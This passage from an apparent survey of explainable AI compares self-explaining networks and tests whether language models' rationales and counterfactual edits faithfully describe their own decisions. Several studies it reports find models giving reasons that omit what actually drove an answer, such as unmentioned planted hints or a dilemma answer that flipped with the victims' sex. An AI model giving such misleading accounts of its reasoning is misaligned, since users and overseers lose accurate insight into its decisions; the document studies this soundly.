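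Babiker argues that users need several kinds of explanation and should be able to switch between them. The thesis provides word scores, rationales, contrasts and a breakdown of texts into phrases, but Babiker lists counterfactual explanations among the kinds it does not cover. Adding constraints to the loss made training about five times slower.

### Phrases from the text and from the training data

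*SELFEXPLAIN* (Rajagopal, Balachandran and colleagues, 2021) adds two explanation layers to a pretrained language network. A parser first divides the sentence into phrases. The local layer subtracts the vector for the whole sentence from the vector for a phrase, and uses the result to estimate the class probabilities without that phrase. The phrase's relevance is the resulting drop in the probability of the predicted class. The global layer retrieves the five or ten phrases most similar to the sentence from all the phrases in the training data.

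Each layer also makes its own prediction of the class, and training minimises

L = L_main + α L_global + β L_local

where each loss compares one of the three predictions with the correct class. With α and β at 0.1, the explanation layers didn't harm accuracy. On a set of film-review sentences called SST-2, accuracy rose from 93.4% to 94.6% with XLNet as the underlying network and from 94.8% to 95.1% with RoBERTa. The largest loss on any of the five datasets was 0.2 points.

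In one negative sentence from the data, a reviewer jokes that a film felt as long as the Iditarod, a dog-sled race that lasts for days. The local layer picked "for days", and the global layer retrieved "exploitation piece" and "heart attack" from other reviews. Rajagopal and colleagues call the retrieved phrases global because they come from the training data. But the network retrieves a new set for every sentence, so each set explains one prediction rather than the class. Getting class concepts would require collecting the phrases retrieved for many negative reviews and grouping them into themes. The network also measures influence by similarity alone, which doesn't show whether the prediction would have been different if "heart attack" had been missing from the training data.

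There is some evidence that the local phrases matter. When the researchers deleted the top phrases from 50 sentences, the network's accuracy fell by about 14%. They also trained a separate BERT network to predict the class from the explanations alone. It was right 84% of the time with the local phrases and 93% with the retrieved phrases, compared with 90% with the full sentences. Rajagopal and colleagues think the retrieved phrases help to clarify the sentence. The phrases may instead reveal the prediction of SelfExplain, which is a more accurate classifier than the BERT network. For example, "heart attack" may indicate that SelfExplain classified the review as negative.

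The explanation layers might also be explaining their own predictions instead of the main one. The researchers therefore measured how often the three predictions agree on SST-2. Agreement with the main prediction, measured by F1, was 96.6% for the local layer and 100% for the global layer. Accuracy alone could produce much of this agreement, since two classifiers that are each right 94.6% of the time and make their mistakes independently would agree on about 90% of two-class examples. Even perfect agreement on the class would not show that two layers reached it for the same reasons.

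### A separate passage for each concept

Many reviews judge several things at once, and one rationale can't show how the judgements add up. Antognini and Faltings (2021), in *Rationalization through Concepts*, present ConRAT, a network that selects one passage for each of K concepts. In a beer review, one passage might cover the taste, another the smell and a third the appearance. A selector then switches off concepts that the review doesn't mention. Another part of the network reads each remaining passage and gives every class a score, and the final scores are

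Σₖ αₖ sₖ Pₖ

where Pₖ contains the class scores from passage k, sₖ is 1 if concept k is present and 0 if not, and αₖ is a learned weight that stays the same for every review.

The network learns from the overall rating of each beer, without concept labels, so it needs two extra losses to keep the concepts distinct. One penalises passages that share words. For example, if two 20-word passages have five words in common, the penalty grows by 5² + 5² = 50. The other penalises passages with similar vectors, because the network could otherwise select two sentences about taste and treat them as different concepts.

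According to Antognini and Faltings, the resulting concepts matched the aspects that people had marked in the reviews, and ConRAT predicted ratings better than rationale models trained on each aspect separately. An ordinary network that reads the whole review can also serve as a teacher during training to narrow any remaining gap in accuracy. The user has to choose K and the passage length carefully, because ten passages of 20 words would cover the whole of a 200-word review.

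ConRAT's passages are rationales, and it uses them to compute its prediction. Its concepts are harder to classify. Both good and bad reviews discuss "taste", so that concept isn't associated with either class. The weight αₖ shows how much taste counts in general, but not what kind of remark about taste makes a beer review positive. That information is in Pₖ, which is different for every review.

The sum does make it easy to test the effect of a concept. Suppose the taste passage adds 1.5 in favour of "positive", the smell passage adds 0.6 and the appearance passage subtracts 1.2. The total is 0.9, so the network classifies the review as positive. Switching off taste changes the total to −0.6 and the class to "negative". But deleting the taste passage from the review might not have the same effect, because the network would process the shortened review from scratch and might select another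 passage for taste, or different ones for the other concepts. Antognini and Faltings also acknowledge that nothing prevents ConRAT from relying on misleading patterns in the data.

### Rationales that learn from edited texts

A strict rationale must overlap every counterfactual change, so edited texts can help identify which words a rationale should include. CREST, a framework published by Marcos Treviso, Alexis Ross and colleagues in 2023, uses this connection. A first network learns to select rationales. An editor then masks the selected words and fills the gaps with text for another class, much as MiCE does. A new rationale network then trains on both the original and edited texts, with an extra loss that encourages it to select the words the editor changed.

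Treviso and colleagues reported that training on the edited texts gave better rationales and more robust predictions. CREST provides both a rationale and an actual edit to the input, a combination that most of the other systems lack, but it provides no class concepts. A separate network writes the edits before the final classifier is trained. An edit that changed the first network's prediction might not change the final classifier's, so a user has to run the final classifier on each edit before calling it a counterfactual change.

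Newer self-explaining networks don't necessarily give more kinds of explanation. The 2025 network for business process monitoring from the first section and Dai and Goebel's 2026 system both focus on giving parts of the input that are sufficient for the prediction.

### Concepts and changes in one model

*Counterfactual Concept Bottleneck Models* (Dominici, Giannini and colleagues, 2024) extends the concept bottleneck, which predicts a class from named concepts alone. Its example is a knee X-ray with the concepts "narrow joint space" and "bone spurs" and two possible grades of arthritis. An ordinary concept bottleneck lets a doctor change a concept by hand and see the effect on the grade. The new model can also propose changes itself when the doctor asks why the grade was not 1.

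It does so in several steps. The network turns the picture into a list of numbers z, a concept predictor turns z into concepts c, and a class predictor turns c into a class y. When the user names another class y′, a generator receives z, c, y and y′ and produces a second list, z′. The *same* concept predictor turns z′ into new concepts c′, and the same class predictor checks whether they lead to y′. Apart from terms that keep z and z′ close to standard probability distributions, training maximises

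λ₁ log p(c | z) + log p(y | c) + λ₃ log p(y′ | c′) − λ₅ × distance(z, z′)

together with a similar distance term. The first two terms reward correct concepts and classes, the third rewards changes that reach the target, and the distance keeps those changes small. During training, the program picks y′ at random for each picture, so the generator learns to answer questions about any class.

Dominici and colleagues tested the model on simple shapes, sums of handwritten digits and photographs of birds. They report accuracy comparable to ordinary networks and earlier concept bottlenecks. The generator doesn't need a new search for each picture, and sampling z′ several times can give several alternatives. It can also work backwards from a corrected class. If a doctor is sure that the grade should be 1, they can enter it, and the model suggests which concepts it may have predicted wrongly.

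Dominici and colleagues also compared this joint training with adding a generator to a finished concept bottleneck. Joint training changed the model being explained. It came to rely on fewer concepts, and its class predictions responded more strongly when someone changed a concept. This is probably because the loss rewards reaching another class through small changes, which is easier when the class prediction depends on only a few concepts.

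The simpler explanations here are true of the model, but a model that relies on fewer signs may be more fragile. If an X-ray grade used to depend on five signs and now depends on two, misreading one of them is more likely to change the grade. That risk could matter more to a hospital than a shorter explanation.

The proposed changes are to concepts, not to the picture. "The joint space is no longer narrow" is much easier to understand than thousands of altered pixels, but changing the concept directly skips the concept predictor. No one has edited the X-ray and run it through the network again. As in Doumanoglou and colleagues' chess experiment, the effect of a change inside the network could poorly predict the network's output for an X-ray that really differed in that way. The model doesn't provide an extractive rationale either, because it never marks where in the X-ray it found bone spurs.

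### Adding explanations to a finished model

A bank that wants to keep its present loan model could instead use a post hoc wrapper that produces several forms of explanation. ConLUX (Junhao Liu, Haonan Yu and Xin Zhang, 2024) uses large pretrained models to find concepts in an input, such as topics in a text or objects in a picture. It then applies four existing explanation methods to these concepts instead of to words or pixels. LIME and Kernel SHAP score each concept's contribution, Anchors finds conditions that are enough to keep the prediction, and LORE produces rules, including counterfactual ones.

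ConLUX therefore uses the same set of concepts to express both sufficient conditions and counterfactuals. Each explanation covers only one input, so listing the concepts for a whole class would require many explanations. The four methods also remain separate, so LIME's additive model and LORE's decision tree can give conflicting explanations of the same prediction despite using the same concepts.

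For image networks, a 2024 framework called WWW (for "what, where and why") names the concepts that individual neurons respond to, estimates how much those neurons matter and marks where the concepts appear in a picture. This connects an explanation of the class as a whole with the evidence in a single image, but it doesn't produce an edited image that would change the predicted class.

### One calculation or several?

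The table lists what each system supplies. Its last column gives the parts that a programmer could remove after training without changing any prediction.

| System | Rationale | Class concepts | Counterfactual change | Removable parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RANCC | selected words | the class itself, plus word lists | no | class vectors |
| DISK-CSV | scored words | one vector per class | no, but easy to compute | the large network |
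| Babiker's contrastive network | scored words | one vector per class | no | class vectors |
| SelfExplain | scored phrases | similar training phrases for each input | no | both explanation layers |
| ConRAT | one passage per concept | unnamed concepts, not tied to a class | no | none |
| CREST | selected words | no | edited text | the editor |
| Counterfactual concept bottleneck | no | named concepts | changed concepts | the generator |
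| ConLUX | sufficient concepts | no | rules about concepts | the whole wrapper |
| WWW | marked image regions | neuron concepts | no | the whole wrapper |

If a part can be removed, its explanation is a separate output trained alongside the prediction. SelfExplain's local layer and its classifier use the same sentence vector, so they plausibly rely on similar evidence, but the design doesn't guarantee it. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that such explanations need the same tests as post hoc ones.

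A removable generator is less of a problem when it proposes changes than when it gives reasons, because anyone can put the concepts it proposes into the class predictor and see whether the class changes. This test shows when a proposed change fails, though the generator may still miss a smaller change that works. There is no equally quick test of whether SelfExplain's "heart attack" influenced a prediction.

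In their X-ray example, Dominici and colleagues also give the class predictor's output for three combinations of concepts, which shows how the predictor could supply a missing explanation.

| Narrow joint space | Bone spurs | Predicted grade |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 2 |
| yes | no | 2 |
| no | yes | 1 |

A patient with both signs gets grade 2, and the grade stays the same if the bone spurs are removed. The narrow joint space is therefore sufficient for grade 2, so it is a kind of concept-level rationale. It is also the concept that must change to get grade 1, so the rationale and the counterfactual overlap, as the duality requires. Testing the class predictor on many such combinations would show what it associates with each grade.

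So one small class predictor could answer all three questions consistently, as DISK-CSV's word sums could. A program has to check only four combinations of two concepts, but the 112 concepts of a common bird model have more than 10^33 combinations, so an exact search is practical only if the class predictor has a simple form, such as a weighted sum. The answers would also explain only the step from the concepts to the class. If the network had inferred "bone spurs" from a hospital's label in the corner of the X-ray, the label would not appear in any of the answers.

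Retraining also can't explain decisions that an earlier model made. If Dun & Bradstreet replaced its credit model with a self-explaining one, the new model might give CK a clear rationale and a useful counterfactual change, but neither would explain why the old model had refused her.

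## Can a language model give all three when asked?

A bank that assesses loan applications with a language model can get explanations without retraining the model or adding another program. Its staff can ask which part of an application led to a refusal, what the model associates with refusals in general, and what would have to differ for an approval. The model will answer all three questions fluently, but it can also write a convincing reason for a decision that someone else made. A fluent answer is therefore no evidence that it describes the model's own decision, and each kind of self-explanation has to be compared with what the model does.

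### Testing an edit on the model that wrote it

Counterfactual changes are the easiest to test, because anyone can run the model again on the edited input. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, ran this test in three steps. The model first classifies a text. It then receives the text and its own label, with an instruction to change as little of the text as possible to reverse the label. Finally, the same model classifies the edited text without seeing the earlier steps.

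The test doesn't require the first label to be correct. In one sample prompt, the model answers "yes" when asked whether "An animal is running outside" implies that a dog is chasing a ball across a field. That is wrong, since the animal could be a horse. But if replacing "animal" with "cat" changes the answer to "no", the edit is still a valid counterfactual for this model.

The researchers tested ten models from the Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. The tasks were to judge the sentiment of film reviews and to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The table compares the flip rates of the smallest and largest model in each family, averaged over three wordings of the request.

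| Family | Film reviews: smallest | Film reviews: largest | Implication: smallest | Implication: largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 (1 and 70 billion) | 4.2% | 89.3% | 19.8% | 88.5% |
| Qwen-2.5 (1.5 and 72 billion) | 12.4% | 87.3% | 51.4% | 93.6% |

Across all settings, the rank correlation between size and flip rate was 0.87, where 1 would mean that a larger model always did better. The flip rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in size, but the rise was not steady. On film reviews, the Llama models averaged 4% at 1 billion parameters, 46% at 3 billion and 90% at 8 billion, and the 70-billion model did no better. Qwen's results were also flat between 32 and 72 billion on both tasks, though Llama's flip rate on the implication task kept rising after 8 billion parameters, from 63% to 88.5%. The 12-point figure therefore describes how small models improve with size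 and is not a sound basis for predicting the results of much larger ones.

Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that larger models are better at finding the evidence behind their own decisions. The flip rate alone can't establish this, because larger models may just be better editors, and a good editor can turn a negative review into a positive one for almost any classifier. In McAleese and Keane's comparison, GPT-4-Turbo changed 88% of another classifier's predictions on film reviews, even though it wasn't explaining its own decisions.

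### When a rationale limits the edit

Kalyvas and colleagues compared three ways of asking for an edit. The first asked for a rationale and then for an edit to those words, which seems sensible because a rationale identifies the words that matter. The second asked only for the edit, and the third did the same but kept the original classification in the conversation. The researchers also measured the share of changes that fell on evidence marked by ERASER's annotators, and how close the edited text was to the original (1 means identical). The table averages their results for both tasks.

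| Request | Flip rate, all ten models | Flip rate, Qwen with 14 billion or more | Changes within marked evidence | Closeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit only | 62% | 90% | 40% | 0.75 |
| Edit, with the first answer in view | 65% | 91% | 43% | 0.76 |
| Rationale first, then edit | 63% | 84% | 46% | 0.80 |

Asking for a rationale first made the edits smaller and moved them towards the evidence that people had marked. Kalyvas and colleagues add that it made the edits less faithful, but this depends on the comparison. The flip rate was higher than for the plain request in 11 of 20 settings, mostly with smaller models, and lower in all six settings with the larger Qwen models. These larger models are among the most capable they tested, and the ones a company would be most likely to use.

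They suggest that these edits reflect the structure of the prompt rather than what drives the decision. The prompt allows changes only to the words on the model's list, so an incomplete list can make a successful edit impossible. But a failed edit doesn't prove that the rationale was false, as "great" in the toy film review shows.

A user who gets a strict rationale and a counterfactual change separately can check that they overlap, as the duality requires. This check is uninformative if the prompt tells the model to edit only the words in its rationale, because the two will then overlap whether or not either is faithful.

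The closeness scores can also be misleading, because an edit that changes almost nothing scores well even if it fails to change the answer. On the implication task, the 3-billion-parameter Llama model had the highest closeness of all after giving a rationale, at 0.89, but only a quarter of its edits changed the answer.

### Edits that are too large or too small

Closeness to the original doesn't show whether an even smaller edit would have worked, and ordinary text has too many possible edits to check. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by using very small tables of data, which the researchers turned into sentences for the model. In one task, the model predicted from age and education alone whether a person earned more than $50,000. The 80 ages and 24 levels of education give 1,920 possible people, so the researchers could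 ask the model about every one of them. A program could then use the answers to find the smallest change that would alter the model's prediction for any person. Two other tasks, on house prices and heart disease, had four features each.

The distance between the original input and the changed one was the difference in each feature divided by that feature's range, averaged over the features. Houses had between one and five bedrooms, so adding a bedroom changed that feature by a quarter of its range. With the other three features unchanged, the distance was 0.06. A distance of 1 would mean that every feature had moved from one end of its range to the other.

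The seven models included OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and its reasoning model o3. When the prompt asked for a counterfactual without mentioning the size of the change, o3's counterfactuals changed its own prediction every time. But they were larger than the smallest change that would have worked, by an average of 0.16 for income, 0.42 for house prices and 0.50 for heart disease. When asked what would make a cheaper house worth over $1.5 million, o3 proposed the largest house in the data 46% of the time, with 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors. These answers were correct about the model but told the owner almost nothing.

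When the prompt asked for the *smallest* change, the models often made edits that were too small to change the prediction. On the income task, the average share of edits that worked fell from 97% to 36%. Across all tasks, the models found the exact smallest change in only 15% of cases, and no model exceeded 32% on any task. For a rejected applicant, an edit that is too small is worse than one that is too large, because she could follow the advice and be refused again.

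Mayne, Kearns and colleagues investigated why the edits failed. Unstable answers did not explain the failures, at least for Llama 3.3 70B on the income task, because 91% of its failed edits also failed under all 50 rewordings of the question. Poor arithmetic did not explain o3's failures either, since o3 correctly picked the nearest of four houses in all 1,000 trials. In 30 samples of reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 70B, the distance comparisons were correct, but the text often described the classifier as an outside system and did not address whether the model's own answer would change. Instructing the model to predict its own answers raised the share of successful edits only from 21% to 23%.

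These results seem to conflict with the flip rates of around 90% for small edits to film reviews. Those rates are probably high because replacing "dull" with "engaging" moves a review well past the point where the label changes, so the editor doesn't need to know where that point is. With an age or a floor area, finding the smallest edit requires knowing the exact number at which this model changes its answer.

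Edits that are too large are still useful, because a program can trim them, as CFNOW does. The language model then only has to suggest a starting point, and rerunning the model being explained provides the evidence.

### A target that the model can see

A rerun is informative only if the model's input doesn't reveal the expected answer. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, 2025) tested seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on six datasets, including school mathematics problems. In one problem, someone puts 2 pounds of jelly beans in a box, adds enough brownies to triple the weight, adds another 2 pounds and then doubles the total, which makes 16. The researchers asked Llama-3.1-70B to change the problem so that its answer would be 25. It changed the first 2 pounds to 3, when 3.5 would have given 25. The correct answer to the new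 problem is 22, but the model answered 26.

For most models, fewer than one in ten of these edits produced the target answer in a fresh conversation. Success rose sharply when the earlier conversation was still in the model's context, for example from 0% to 86% for a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters. The problem was the same in both cases, so the target number in the conversation probably influenced the answer. A user who asks "and what would you answer now?" in the same chat could therefore get false confirmation of a bad explanation.

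Asking for a rationale first had mixed effects here too. On a set of decisions such as whether to grant a loan, it cut Llama-3.3-70B's success rate from 90% to 47%, while on mathematics it raised the same Mistral model's rate from 0% to 72%. The larger model of each pair did better in 12 of 18 comparisons, although Dehghanighobadi and colleagues write that smaller models tend to succeed more often. Their results agree better than their claim does with the trend in the Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 families.

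### Words that the model says mattered

Rationales need a different test, because a list of important words doesn't provide a new input. Brandl and Eberle, in *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, asked four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters to copy out the words that supported their answers, then compared these with words people had marked. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

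Agreement depended heavily on the task. For short English sentences from film reviews, it was mostly between 0.4 and 0.6. For news articles that might contain signs of forced labour, it was 0.21 to 0.48 for excessive overtime, which has clear keywords such as "hours", but only 0.12 to 0.17 for abuse of a worker's vulnerability, which articles may describe in many ways. For claims about climate change, it was 0.12 to 0.24.

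Low agreement with people doesn't make a rationale unfaithful, so Brandl and Eberle also masked the selected words a few at a time and measured how far the model's preference for the correct answer fell. The models' own rationales did at least as well as the human ones, especially for the first tenth of the text to be masked. Masking them also had a stronger effect at first than masking the words chosen by two post hoc methods that score each word from the network's internal calculations.

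This comparison somewhat favors the model's rationales over the post hoc methods. A model's rationale doesn't rank its words, so the researchers tested which words caused the largest drop and masked those first. For the post hoc methods, they used each method's own ranking. When they masked the words of a model's rationale in random order, the effect was smaller. The comparison with human rationales is fairer, because the researchers chose the masking order for those in the same way.

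The post hoc methods often gave high scores to the marker that opens a text, to web addresses and to names such as "Reuters". These are hard to read as explanations, but a developer may need to see some of them. If a model had learned that articles from one news agency usually report forced labour, the developer would need to discover that it relied on the agency's name, as with the hospital in the Vanderbilt records. A self-explanation that quotes only relevant-looking evidence would hide this. The experiment didn't test for this problem, and for the film reviews and news articles it asked for rationales only after correct answers. Its favourable results therefore don't cover wrong predictions, which users most need explained.

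### Does a written reason help predict the next answer?

Free-text rationales are even harder to test, since there may be no words to mask. One approach is to plant a hint in the question. If the hint changes the answer and the written reason doesn't mention it, the reason has left out something that affected the answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 paper by Chen, Benton and colleagues, is one of several that apply this test, and it finds that models don't always mention the hint. But the test works only when the hint changes the model's answer, which happens less and less often with newer models.

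Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore test whether a reason helps an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. They took real records from seven datasets, such as patients with possible heart disease, and paired records that differed in at most two features. Five other language models saw the model's answer to the first case and predicted its answer to the second, both with and without its explanation. The score is

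(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, for example, the explanation has removed a third of the errors and the score is 0.33.

The study covered 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the newest models tested in this section. Every model's explanations helped the predictors on average, with scores from 11% to 36.5%. The conclusion was the same when the predictors read the model's reasoning trace, the text it writes before answering, instead of the explanation meant for users. Scores rose steadily with size among the small and medium-sized Qwen 3 models but showed no clear trend among the commercial ones. This is consistent with how flip rates levelled off in the older Qwen and Llama models.

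Some explanations were much worse than the average. Depending on the model, between 5% and 15% led all five predictors to the wrong answer. The rate was 15.1% for the smallest Qwen model, 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Nothing in the first answer suggested that the sex of the victims mattered.

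Explanations were least useful for moral dilemmas like this one, with an average score of 6%, compared with 43% for predicting diabetes. Random variation in the models' answers explains only part of the low scores. The researchers ran two of the models many times and calculated the best possible score for an observer who always knew the most likely answer. That score was 78% for one model and 91% for the other, but both models scored about 35%.

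### How much comes from self-knowledge?

Any sensible explanation might help an observer, even if another model wrote it. Mayne, Kang and colleagues therefore replaced each explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer. The table shows the scores for the three most capable models in each family.

| Family | With its own explanations | With another family's explanations |
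|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

A model's own explanations were better than an outsider's in every family, so they contain something an outsider can't work out from the answer. Reasoning traces can't be the only source of this advantage, since the Gemma models don't write any. But the advantage is small, as an outsider's explanation provided 88% to 95% of the benefit. The observer therefore learned mostly how a capable model would approach the case, rather than anything particular to the model in question. The same may be true of successful edits to film reviews.

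All the observers in that study were language models. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* also tested 28 people, who predicted GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. With GPT-4's explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. Language models making the same kind of prediction improved far more, by an average of about 15 or 30 percentage points depending on how capable they were. Part of this larger gain may be because the models could choose not to predict when they had no explanation.

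Participants' comments show how an explanation can mislead. One participant had read that mail carriers have a less dangerous job than some others and concluded that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. The inference sounded reasonable, but the explanation didn't include what decided GPT-4's second answer. Participants predicted answers best when the new question involved a criterion stated explicitly in the explanation.

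GPT-4 is an old model, and current ones may give people better explanations of themselves. But a score from language-model observers is a poor substitute for a study with people. The language model's predictions matched the participants' only about 60% of the time, compared with about 50% for random guessing.

How much an explanation helps also depends on the type of output. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* applies the same idea to longer texts. Explanations helped readers predict how a model would summarise news, but left much room for improvement when the model made medical suggestions.

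### Can a model state its own general rules?

None of these experiments prompts a model for a list of class concepts, but some explanations contain a general rule that a user can check. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* describes a model that answers "yes" to the question "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would expect it to answer "yes" for penguins too. If it answers "no", the rule doesn't describe the model's behavior, even though the answer about penguins is correct.

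Class concepts usually describe tendencies, so a single exception does not refute them as it would refute a rule about *all* birds. If a model lists praise for the acting as a theme of positive reviews, one negative review that praises the acting proves little. An auditor would need to add such praise to many reviews, remove it from many others and record how often the label changed. The auditor would also need to test themes that the model left out, since its list may be incomplete.

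The complete maps that Mayne, Kearns and colleagues made would allow an exact test of the model's stated rule. A researcher could ask the model for its rule about high incomes, apply that rule to all 1,920 possible people and count how often the result differs from the model's actual answer.

Their results also suggest that models may answer a question about one case as if it were about the whole class. When asked to change a person's details so that it would predict a high income, Llama 3.3 70B often chose an age between 30 and 50 and a bachelor's degree. O3 often chose the largest house. These answers are closer to a typical or extreme member of the target class than to a small change in the original person or house. They were poor counterfactual changes, though they might have been useful answers to a question about class concepts.

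### Training a model to describe itself

Ordinary training does little to teach a model to predict its own behavior. As Mayne, Kearns and colleagues point out, a model first learns to predict text about the outside world, and later training rewards it for good answers, not for correctly predicting what it would answer in another conversation. They think new training objectives will probably be necessary. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues also propose making counterfactual explanation part of training.

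Several research groups have begun to train models to report on themselves. Mayne, Kang and colleagues cite work from 2025 and 2026 in which extra training made models better at describing their internal information, and they think the improvement may carry over to explanations. They also examined successive versions of the open model Olmo 3 and found signs that its explanations became more faithful during the later stages of training. Their score could serve as a training reward, so that a model would learn to write explanations that let others predict its behaviour.

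The flip test could supply training examples without human labels. A program would edit an input, rerun the model, record whether the answer changed, and then train the model to predict the result. For class concepts, the program could instead remove a feature found by a sparse autoencoder and train the model to predict the effect on its answer.

Rewarding the model for every edit that changes the answer would reinforce o3's tendency to propose the largest house, so the reward would also have to be smaller for larger edits. Training also changes the model, so the recorded answers gradually go out of date and the program has to collect new ones. A model can become easier to predict either by describing its decisions better or by making simpler decisions. Dominici and colleagues' joint training made the decisions simpler, since their network came to rely on fewer concepts. To tell which change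 had occurred, researchers would have to compare the model's answers before and after training, as well as its explanations.

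## Do people understand more with a matched explanation, or with several?

Researchers study which explanations help people, not only which ones they like, by showing them explanations of a model and then testing what they can do. These experiments are relevant to two ways of serving different users. One is to match the explanation to the person, for example by giving a rejected applicant a counterfactual change and an engineer a list of class concepts. The other is to give everyone several kinds of explanation at once.

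### Four tests and a rating

Two of the tests measure simulatability. In forward simulation, a person studies some of the model's predictions with their explanations and then predicts its output for new inputs. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees one input, the model's prediction and an explanation, and predicts what the model will do after someone changes the input. The third test measures how often people make the right decision with the model's help. The fourth measures appropriate reliance, meaning whether people follow the model when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong.

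A person can do well on a test of decision accuracy and badly on a test of how well they understand the model. Suppose a model judges 80% of loan applications correctly and a loan officer working alone judges 65% correctly. An officer who copies every output gains 15 percentage points in accuracy, but has learned nothing about the model and repeats all its mistakes. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) note in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that in earlier studies explanations improved decisions only when the AI alone was more accurate than both the person and the best human-AI team. Those gains may have come from people deferring more to the more accurate AI.

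Simulation tests avoid this problem because the right answer is whatever the model does, even when the model is wrong. But they are a poor guide to how well people make decisions. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) found that neither results on simpler substitute tasks nor people's ratings predicted results on real decision tasks.

Ratings measure how clear, satisfying or trustworthy an explanation seems, which is closer to plausibility than to understanding. Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, describe an earlier experiment with a simulated blood-sugar app. People who saw contrastive rules felt they understood the app better than people who saw no explanation, but they were no better at predicting its output and tended to follow its advice even when it was wrong.

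Language models are poor substitutes for people in these tests, partly because, as *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns, they can bypass the explanation.

### Four explanations together

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) tested whether a combination of explanations works better than one. They ran 39 tests with 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. Each test applied one method to either sentences from film reviews or records of people whose income the model had to classify as above or below $50,000.

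Four of the five methods each gave a single explanation. LIME scored the most important features. Anchor gave a rule that preserves the prediction with high probability, which is a kind of rationale. The decision-boundary method gave counterfactual changes by listing edits that lead to a different prediction. The prototype method used a specially built model that had learned typical examples of each class, and showed the one most similar to the input. The fifth method, the composite, combined the other four. It came close to giving a user all three kinds of explanation at once, but it lacked a true list of class concepts.

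In the forward test, participants studied 16 predictions without explanations and then predicted the model's output for new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and repeated the test on the same inputs. Half of the model's predictions in this test were wrong, so a participant who always gave the true answer would score 50%. The counterfactual test also had a round without explanations and a round with them.

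The table shows the change in accuracy after participants received explanations, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals. The first two columns group the answers by type of data, and the last two group the same answers by type of test.

| Method | Film reviews | Income records | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +11.3 ± 8.8 | +5.7 ± 9.1 | +5.3 ± 10.6 |
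| Anchor | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 | +0.9 ± 10.5 | +5.7 ± 7.9 |
| Prototype | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 | −2.6 ± 9.6 | +9.5 ± 8.6 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 | −0.9 ± 11.9 | +2.5 ± 11.6 |
| Composite | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 | −2.1 ± 8.5 | +7.4 ± 9.4 |

Of the 20 results, only those for LIME on income records and prototypes on the counterfactual test are statistically significant. If no method worked, chance would still produce about one significant result in 20. The composite had no clear effect anywhere, and on income records it did much worse than LIME, although it included LIME's scores. But the intervals are wide, so a real benefit of several points remains possible, especially on the counterfactual test.

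Memory may explain why results differed between the two tests. Participants could see the explanation while answering the counterfactual test, but in the forward test they had to remember what they had learned, which some found difficult. Those given the composite had to study 16 examples with four explanations each.

Participants also rated how well each explanation showed "why the system thought what it did", on a scale from 1 to 7. The composite got 5.1 on income records, second only to LIME's 5.4, even though it had barely changed accuracy. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that participants who rated an explanation highly were more likely to answer correctly. For film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of somewhere between −2.9 and +5.2 points.

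One failure shows why combining explanations may not help. The model labelled "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" positive. The prediction changed to negative when "bittersweet" became "teary", "rich" became "vibrant" and "human" became "devoid". Only 7 of 13 answers were correct about this change. Anchor's rule was that "bittersweet" is enough for a positive prediction, which doesn't apply to a sentence without that word. The decision-boundary method gave an edit that changed the prediction, but it replaced different words, so participants couldn't easily tell whether it was relevant. Hase and Bansal conclude that explanations need to distinguish sufficient factors from necessary ones. A rationale and a counterfactual change together contain some of that information, but the reader has to know which is which and work out what they imply for a new case.

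### What a counterfactual adds to a reason

Warren and colleagues compared two types of explanation for a simulated app that checks whether someone is over the legal alcohol limit for driving. The app used a standard formula with five features: units drunk, body weight, drinking time, gender and whether the stomach was full. They assigned 127 people to three groups. The causal group read explanations such as "John is over the limit because he drank 4 units". The counterfactual group read that he would have been under the limit with 3 units instead of 4. The control group read only that he was over the limit.

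Participants predicted the app's answer in 40 cases and received the explanation after each one. They then predicted another 40 without explanations. The table gives average accuracy over both phases, and each rating is the sum of the answers to eight questions.

| Group | Accuracy | Satisfaction | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
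| Control | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

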